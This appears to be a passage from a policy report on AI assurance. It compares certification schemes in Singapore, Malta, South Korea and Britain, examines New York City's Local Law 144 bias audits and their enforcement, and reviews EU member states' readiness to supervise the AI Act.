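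IMDA then drafted a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks in the consultation version: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to deliberate attacks. These do not include unequal treatment of groups, so a company could follow the guidelines for a chatbot that interviews job applicants without comparing its results for men and women.

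IMDA and the foundation also turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 to keep matching companies with testers. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) described it as ongoing in May 2026. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the sandbox's eleven principles correspond to several international frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. That could help a company reuse its test results abroad, although no foreign regulator has to accept them.

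### Malta offered certificates early

Malta tried state certification long before the EU adopted the AI Act. In October 2019, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) announced that it was extending its certification of blockchain software to AI. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) called this "the world’s first national AI certification programme".

Under the blockchain scheme, the MDIA sent a company's software to an accredited systems auditor to be examined in detail. If the software passed, the company could buy an official certificate for €40,000, which it had to renew after two years. When the government announced the AI programme, Lovin Malta reported that the country had four accredited auditors.

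It is unclear how many AI systems the MDIA certified. *Recognitions*, the MDIA's overview of its current offerings, does not name the 2019 AI programme or give a number of certificates. An authority with many customers would probably advertise them, so demand was presumably low.

The price alone could explain that, if AI companies faced the same fee. A start-up would have had to pay €40,000 for a certificate that no law required and no foreign authority had to recognise. The MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that certification was not mandatory, but that EU policy might change this. Companies that expected EU rules also had a reason to wait, since they might have had to repeat the work under different criteria.

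The MDIA now offers a more flexible scheme, the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework, with graded levels for technologies of different risk. MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) gives Malta's environment ministry a level 1 recognition for an AI pilot project in utilities, valid for all of 2026. The accompanying letter is dated 16 April, so the recognition also covers the three and a half months before the ministry received it.

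### South Korea's certificates cover different things

South Korean organisations have shown more interest. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, issues the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). In July 2026, the telecoms company KT obtained it for a language model with 32 billion parameters that other businesses can use for customer service and office work. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) reports that this was KT's second certificate and the first time in South Korea that successive models from one series had passed.

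Two months earlier, the TTA had awarded the first CAT in the scheme's governance category to the government of Gyeonggi Province for the way it organises its use of AI, Digital Today reported. The TTA assessed the province against ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt AI. A buyer who sees the CAT mark therefore has to find out whether the assessors examined a model or an organisation. Neither certificate covers a particular high-impact use, so a bank that built loan-screening software on KT's model would still have to test the software.

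These "firsts" came in 2026, which suggests that the total is still small, though neither article gives a figure. The scheme may be growing, since KT returned with a newer model and the TTA has found a customer in a new category.

Companies apply partly because South Korea's AI law requires public bodies to give certified products priority consideration. KT also sells to businesses that care about security and reliability, and its head of AI research expects models to compete more on reliability in future. Exports are another motive. Hyundai AutoEver, a software company in the Hyundai group, received a separate certificate for industrial AI in 2024. At the time, a trade ministry official promised to work with foreign certifiers so that companies could get certified abroad without more tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification*.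 Malta's certificate offered no comparable advantage in 2019.

Publicity probably matters too. Yun's article quotes KT's scores on public benchmarks, including a success rate of about 87% on one test of practical tasks. It gives no results from the certification itself, so a customer learns that the model passed but not by how much.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, attracts companies outside the technology industry. Jung (2026), in *APR obtains two international AI certifications*, reported that a South Korean beauty company obtained certification in September 2026, along with a second certification called the AI Trust Mark.

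To obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company first decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It then assesses risks and impacts and chooses measures to address them. An annex to the standard lists 38 such measures, called controls, which include recording where data comes from and giving users information about the system. The company need not adopt them all, but it must explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. It also audits itself and has its managers review the results before the outside auditors arrive.

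The auditors work under two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and covers impartiality and the stages of an audit, among other things. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules specific to AI, including requirements for auditors' experience. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for this work as part of an international project.

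Accreditation is voluntary for certifiers, so unaccredited firms can also sell certificates that mention ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers should check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier. They should also read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify the department that builds its customer-service chatbot and leave out the one that builds its hiring software.

If the developer of the emotion-reading program had applied for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the auditors would have checked that it had a procedure for identifying people the program might treat badly, that staff had followed the procedure, and that someone had decided what to do about the results. A careful procedure would have exposed the program's 46% accuracy for people over 70. But the auditors could still have approved the management system if the developer had recorded this weakness, judged it acceptable for an art installation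 and told users about it.

The certificate would still have some value, because a company with no procedure would never have learned about the 46%, and its customers could not have asked about it.

### Volunteers are not typical

Companies chose whether to take part in most of these assessments, which weakens the results as evidence. Companies with good systems have the most to gain from an assessment, and a company that suspects a fault has good reason to avoid one.

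Voluntary assessments can make serious faults look rarer than they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hiring tools have a serious fault. Makers volunteer half of the 900 sound tools for assessment, but only one in ten of the faulty ones, because they suspect a problem with those. The assessors then examine 450 sound tools and ten faulty ones. Even if they catch every fault, they find one in only about 2% of the tools they examine, when the true share is 10%. A government that relied on this figure would greatly underestimate the need for a compulsory regime.

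Passes are also more likely to be made public than failures. KT and the other certified companies appeared in the news because they passed. A company that fails can correct the fault and apply again, try a different certifier or give up, usually without the public hearing about it. Certifiers of management systems must keep most of what they learn confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a strict scheme from one that passes every applicant.

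Autischer and colleagues published a failing result, followed by the measurements that explained it. They were academics assessing an art installation and had no product to sell. Singapore's participants agreed to case studies, which is more openness than most certification schemes require, but the organisers did not require anyone to pass.

A certifier could publish each year, without naming applicants, how many applied, withdrew, failed at first and eventually passed, and which faults were most common. This would show how strict the certifier was, but not what companies that never applied were selling. To find that out, a regulator would have to test a random sample of products on the market.

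### Why Britain started with the assessors

The British government has studied the market for voluntary assessment more closely than most. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, defines "assurance" as all work that measures and communicates whether an AI system is trustworthy. It counts more than 524 companies in this market, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The government found that the quality of their services was hard to judge. Individuals could obtain certificates of competence, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

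The government considered three ways to improve quality:

- certify or register the people who assess AI;
- certify the methods they use, such as a procedure for a bias audit;
- accredit the firms they work for.

The government chose to start with people rather than methods or firms. Certification of AI products was outside the scope of the work, although the government said its approach would complement a product certification regime if one emerged. Its reasons for not starting with methods or firms would apply at least as strongly to products.

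The government's main reason was that the technical standards are too new. Experts still disagree about the best way to assess AI, and the government warned that certifying one method could suggest a consensus that does not exist. A certificate also covers a method only as it was when certified, which makes it harder for a firm to change its tests as knowledge improves. Assessors often combine several methods to suit a client, so a certificate for one of them might be little guide to the quality of the whole assessment.

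The government was also concerned about cost. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products and systems. Approval under that scheme took six months to a year on average, and the government said many companies stayed out because of the price. Accrediting firms raises the same difficulty as before, because an accreditation body needs standards to check them against. The government considered accredited certificates for management systems the most feasible option of this kind in the near term.

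*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government unit RTAU, found that in other fields certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. RTAU still recommended discussing certification early, while standards were still in development.

A professional can also use judgement where standards are missing and keep learning as methods change. But there is no clear route into the job yet. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that assessment firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or impractical. It also concluded that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, so a course in data science would not be enough.

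Assessors also struggle to get information. Companies may refuse to share training data because it is commercially sensitive, or may not know what an assessor needs and fear revealing too much. The government plans guidelines on what to share for each type of assessment. It also mentions secure computing environments that let an assessor examine a system without taking a copy. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted such environments with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

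The plan's weakness is that competent auditors are not necessarily independent. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified but still reported false readings for the plants that hired them. A British code of ethics could help if a professional body expelled members who broke it, as happens in medicine and law. But the planned code is voluntary, and auditors who left the profession's register could keep working unless the law required registration.

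Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession, nine months after announcing it in the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has to write the code of ethics, describe the skills that assessors need and map the information they require from clients in its first year. techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says that customers in fields such as finance and health want independent assessments but that there is not yet a profession to deliver them credibly. techUK's members include firms that sell these services, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong.

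Once this groundwork is done, the consortium can start on a certification scheme for individuals, probably beginning with AI auditors. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, written after the launch, still describes the code and the skills framework as work to be done. On that timetable, Britain is unlikely to have certified AI auditors before the second half of 2027, and it has set no date for certifying the systems they examine.

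## What New York City's mandatory bias audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since 5 July 2023, employers in the city have had to have certain tools audited every year and publish a summary of the results. This has produced a public record, which the EU, Vietnamese and South Korean laws still lack. Researchers have collected and checked the published audits, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

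The City Council passed the law in November 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the agency held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start date twice before it issued final rules in April 2023.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city. The tool must be software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

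The DCWP's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

Suppose two employers use the same program to score CVs. The first gives the score 50% of the weight, the recruiter's opinion 30% and experience 20%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the recruiter's opinion 40% each, so it doesn't need an audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the opinion. The same program scores its applicants, but they don't have the protection of an audit.

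Outsiders can't see these weights. An employer that concludes its tool isn't covered by the law doesn't have to tell anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that conclusion.

While the agency was still writing its rules, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft definition was narrower than the Council had intended. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed the public comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

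A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use, post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

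Employers bear these duties, even though most license their tools from software vendors. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over vendors based elsewhere.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that advances. The groups are the federal government's categories for sex and race, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

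Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

American employers usually compare such a figure with the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages the group. The women's selection rate in the example is exactly at this threshold. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio below 0.8 doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

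Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied as fully as one that publishes 1.0 and may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but in the city the Commission on Human Rights enforces them, not the DCWP.

The auditor can calculate ratios only for applicants whose sex and race are known. The law requires the summary to state how many people the auditor left out for lack of this information, but doesn't require an estimate of how including them might have changed the result.

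| Who the 20 were | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 40 of 100, or 40% | 50 of 100, or 50% | 0.80 |
| All women, none of whom advanced | 40 of 120, or 33% | 50 of 100, or 50% | 0.67 |
| All women, all of whom advanced | 60 of 120, or 50% | 50 of 100, or 50% | 1.00 |
| Ten women and ten men, advancing at the known rates | 44 of 110, or 40% | 55 of 110, or 50% | 0.80 |

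The published figure of 0.8 could therefore reflect either equal treatment or a clear breach of the four-fifths rule. Counting just one more woman who didn't advance would lower the ratio to 0.79. In general, if a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants are unrecorded, Gerchick and colleagues put the group's true selection rate between s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

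For tools that score applicants rather than select them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An earlier draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The published impact ratio would be 1.0, yet an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would interview no women.

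### Few employers posted an audit

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Groves and colleagues counted 19 published audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

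The 95% of employers without an audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, or may use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. Others may be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit somewhere obscure, have decided to keep the results private, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

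Some employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish bad results under a local law. Total fines are hard to predict because the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

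Under these conditions, employers with good results are probably the most willing to publish. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and 96% of the 386 impact ratios in them were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues think employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them may help explain these favourable results. As with voluntary certificates, the public sees results from a selected group of employers and learns little about the rest.

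Employers can argue that the low numbers may reflect honest decisions about whether the law covers their tools. DLA Piper, which advises companies on the law, calls that question "highly fact-specific", and the rules exclude many ordinary ways of using software. A company that lets its recruiters' judgment outweigh the score is following the rules as written. But because it doesn't have to record or file its reasons, it can't easily prove that it acted in good faith.

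The law was meant to help applicants avoid biased tools, but it has done little for them so far. The students often had trouble finding the audits and notices, which employers put in different places on their websites. An applicant who finds a poor ratio has nothing to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

### Auditors struggled to get data

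Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors who worked under the law. The auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and some worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose whichever data made it look best. The study was qualitative, so it does not measure how often this happens.

Part of the difficulty is that the employer hires the auditor and is legally responsible, but the vendor usually holds the training data and knows how the software works. If the vendor refuses to cooperate, the employer can do little except switch products.

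As Cen and Alur point out, the rules leave it to the auditor to decide what access is needed, what evidence to collect, and how to interpret it. One auditor could therefore check the raw records, while another could calculate ratios from a spreadsheet the vendor prepared, and both would satisfy the rules.

Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors who have published reports under Local Law 144, says that auditors must review the company's governance and risk assessment before they can calculate the ratios rigorously. The audit company Eticas instead automated much of the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that Eticas ran into problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups that the law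 covers.

### What the 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations and at least 11 auditors. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had such a report.

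Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has argued that audits of this kind are too narrow. But the researchers published their data and code, so anyone can check their results.

Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the students' finding that 96% of ratios were favourable, because those reports contained about 30 ratios on average and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53%. All of the low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex, and none concerned sex alone.

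Small groups can produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% also doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. If each of the 20 applicants in a group has the same 50% chance of advancing as everyone else, seven or fewer will advance about 13% of the time, which would put the group's ratio below 0.8. An audit with six groups of that size has a better than even chance of showing at least one such ratio. The rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of these chance results but also hides how the tool treats the smallest minorities. Auditors often left out Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants for this reason.

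**Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others. Using the formula above, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group in question. They consider that assumption unrealistic. When they instead divided the unrecorded applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

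Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. But the rules allow an auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Suppose ten equally large employers use one tool. Nine select 50% of men and 50% of women, and the tenth selects 50% of men and 25% of women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that ratio even though its own is 0.5.

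The researchers found signs of such sharing. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue's hiring tools, and many of the results were identical, probably because they came from the same calculations. The rules permit this, but a job seeker who read all four reports might think the companies had been examined separately.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Ratios from data like these don't measure how the tool treats real people.

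Many reports also contained errors or omissions. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one. Some selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The law requires employers to publish the date they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits.

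It was also hard to follow a tool over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or ignored the yearly deadline. Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address, and few reports gave a version number that would show whether the software had changed.

Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no audit that this auditor had marked as failed.

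Outsiders could find these faults only because the law requires publication, whereas European providers will keep their test reports in their own files.

### State auditors test the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a report on the DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account of the report's methods. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI also produced the HireVue reports with identical results.

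The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the state auditors tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's information and complaint line, posing as applicants with a problem. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the DCWP. Many went to other agencies, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

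Even a working telephone line might not have produced many complaints. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page on the law, lists a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice as things people can report. But an applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know that software was involved, and so is unlikely to complain. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers obey the law.

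The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers published the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several.

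The agency had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. Its review therefore left out any employer that had ignored the law completely.

The state auditors blamed the difference in results on poor procedure. The DCWP had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither in these reviews. The Comptroller's office also concluded that the agency could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave it no such power.

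A few months earlier, Mayuga (2025), who then headed the DCWP, told a City Council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination. She said the previous city government had given the agency no new resources for the law, and the agency preferred an "education-first approach". It had held public hearings and met with employers, auditors and civil rights groups, and had received few complaints.

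The DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more use of the technology office, monitoring of the yearly deadline, and interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

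The DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a procedure for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations that state auditors had identified. Limited resources are a fair reason not to inspect every employer, but a weaker reason not to look into cases another agency has already found. Unless the DCWP looks for employers that post nothing, it can't know whether non-compliance is widespread.

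### A stricter agency in 2026

The DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. By November 2026, ten months into his tenure, the agency had more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

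The agency has obtained large penalties under other laws. In early 2026 it won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees, and announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over workers' pay, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Levine's plan for AI also emphasises enforcing existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports.

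It is unclear whether any of this has been applied to Local Law 144. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, a Washington Legal Foundation paper by two lawyers for employers, still warned of what could happen "if" the agency carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. It is also unclear whether the DCWP has fined anyone under the law this year. The two lawyers advise employers not to assume that limited enforcement means low risk, since a structured review can find violations that no applicant would report.

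### Which faults a better law could avoid

Some of the problems in New York come from the way the city wrote this law, and others would trouble any compulsory audit.

| Problem | Main cause | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide in private that they are not covered | Drafting | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever its weight in the decision |
| Nobody knows which audits are missing | Drafting | Require employers to register each tool and file the audit with the agency |
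| No result has consequences | Drafting | Require an explanation or further investigation below a set ratio |
| Scores are compared only at the median | Drafting | Use the cut-off that the employer really applies |
| Pooled or invented data hides an employer's own results | Partly drafting | Show the employer's own results separately and restrict test data |
| Applicants' race or sex is unknown | Any audit of bias | Publish the range of possible ratios |
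| Vendors hold the data | Any audit of bought software | Give vendors a duty to help, where the law can reach them |
| Honest results help opponents in court | Any audit with published results | Decide openly how courts may use them |
| The agency lacks experts | Any mandate | Provide money and staff along with the law |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend several of these changes, including a public collection of audits in a standard format and registration before use. They also want audits to cover disability, pregnancy and age. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, shows why the omission of age matters. It concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, and a bias audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't have measured that bias.

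The hardest choice is whether a low ratio should have consequences. If the city banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, it would ban some fair tools because of a few unlucky applicants in a small group. A ban would also give employers more reason to pool their data, avoid recording race, or decide that the law doesn't cover them. If a low ratio has no consequences, an employer can publish evidence of a serious problem and keep using the tool. The city could avoid both problems by requiring employers to explain low ratios and sending unconvincing explanations to the Commission on Human Rights.

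Even a better-drafted law would leave gaps in the data, because applicants may decline to give their race or sex. Small employers may also never have enough applicants to get a reliable result from their own data. Pooling data from several employers is a sensible way to learn how a tool behaves on average, as long as no employer presents that average as a finding about its own hiring.

Protecting employers from lawsuits might persuade more of them to publish their audits, but it would harm applicants who had suffered discrimination. The fear of lawsuits also matters less if the agency can find out who uses these tools without relying on employers to volunteer the information.

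For that reason, registration would be the most useful change. The city could require every large employer to declare once a year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants and, if it considers the software exempt, why. The EU will require a similar declaration from providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk class. Declaring would be little work for an honest employer, and the city could impose a separate fine for false declarations. The agency could then check a random sample, including declarations from employers that had never posted an audit.

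Even with full compliance, the published ratios wouldn't show whether the law had reduced discrimination. That would require comparing them with figures from before July 2023 or from similar employers outside the city, and the law didn't provide for collecting either. Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, borrow the notices to applicants from New York's framework but not the compulsory audit.

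## Whether regulators and assessors have the capacity

New York's consumer agency had no AI specialists and no extra money to enforce the law on AI hiring tools, and it missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found. A national regime covers many more kinds of system and needs more institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 tasks that the original EU law gave to the national level, including 18 to set up the system of supervision.

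In practice, a regime with compulsory assessment needs:

- an authority with the legal power to inspect systems, order corrections and impose fines;
- staff who can read a technical file and repeat a company's tests;
- computers, suitable test data and secure access to confidential models;
- an accreditation body or ministry that can judge whether an AI assessor is competent;
- enough assessors to deal with applications before the legal deadline;
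- a channel for complaints and incident reports, with someone to act on them.

One missing part of the system can block the others. For example, if a country has nobody to approve assessors, a competent laboratory there can't become a notified body, and a company that needs a certificate has to look for an assessor abroad.

### A third of EU states had named both authorities by June 2026

Each EU member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the assessors. Only nine of the 27 states had named both, according to a Future of Life Institute table last updated on 17 June 2026.

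| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A draft law, an announcement or only one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

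The number has probably risen since then. Poland's lower house had passed its law six days before the update, and Germany's government had sent a bill to parliament. But Germany and France, the EU's two largest economies, still had no national law ten months after the deadline.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists states' single points of contact, the offices that deal with the Commission and with other countries' authorities. In spring 2026 it had eight entries, three of which still awaited a final national decision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counted eight in March. The Commission's list seems to lag behind national decisions. It had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the Future of Life Institute found that all four had named their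 authorities.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture. Its database, dated 1 September, lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They include 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities, and some bodies have more than one role. However, the database includes Austrian and Belgian bodies that the June table describes as expected but not yet appointed. It also seems to leave out some sector regulators, since Ireland alone has named 15 market surveillance authorities. The database therefore shows which bodies governments have in mind for the work, but it is a poor guide to how many can already do it.

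Even a named authority may not have all the powers it needs. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as finished because a law that took effect in August 2025 appointed three authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time, such as the bans, and the government had not yet assigned anyone to enforce the newer duties on chatbots and manipulated images.

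All 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. But these bodies have to request a provider's documents from the market surveillance authority, so in a country without such an authority they have nowhere to send the request. Providers have the same problem with incident reports, which they must send to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

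The Commission can sue a member state that misses the deadline for appointing an authority, which may speed up the appointment but doesn't provide the authority with engineers.

### Staff and budgets

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards. Governments must report on their authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission every two years. The Commission sent them instructions for the first report and also asked whether each state had delegated the checking of assessors to its national accreditation body. National figures on staff and budgets remain hard to find, so it is unclear how many of the designated authorities have anyone who can test an AI system.

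More is known about the Commission's own staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That unit examines general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so its size is little indication of how well hiring or medical software will be supervised. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks, which include supervising systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission expected to fill 15 of those posts with existing staff and recruit for the other 38.

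The number of staff a national authority needs depends mainly on how thoroughly it inspects. If a small country had 1,000 high-risk systems in use and its authority checked 5% of them each year, it would do 50 checks. At 40 working days each, these would take 2,000 days, or about ten full-time inspectors. If each check took a week and a half, as the average test in Singapore's pilot may have done, two inspectors would be enough. But these shorter checks would only be a first inspection and would probably miss faults that only affect small groups.

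These inspectors need the same skills that AI companies and private assessors hire for. An authority can't easily match those employers' salaries, though it can offer work that no company can, such as examining many competitors' systems. The European Commission notes that market surveillance authorities may obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. An authority without programmers would learn very little from this material.

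### How an assessor becomes a notified body

A testing company that wants to certify face-recognition software under the AI Act has to go through these steps:

1. It recruits competent staff, takes out liability insurance and sets up procedures that keep it independent of the companies it will assess. It may not have helped to design the systems.
2. It can obtain accreditation from the national accreditation body. This is optional, but a company without it has to prove its competence with other documents.
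3. It applies to the notifying authority in its own country and states which types of AI system it wants to assess.
4. The authority examines the application and, if satisfied, notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't. If nobody objects, the company can start work as a notified body.

Only the last step has a fixed length. The fourth takes as long as the authority needs, and it can't begin until the state has appointed one. The 2026 amendment helps a little. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, an authority that already approves assessors under a product law, such as the medical devices law, also handles the combined application for AI unless the government names another authority.

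After lawmakers agreed on the new dates, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation can begin only once the EU and the member states have adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no notified body can have received an AI designation for medical devices in 2026. It is unclear whether any has received one for biometric systems or for the other products that can need outside assessment, such as lifts and toys.

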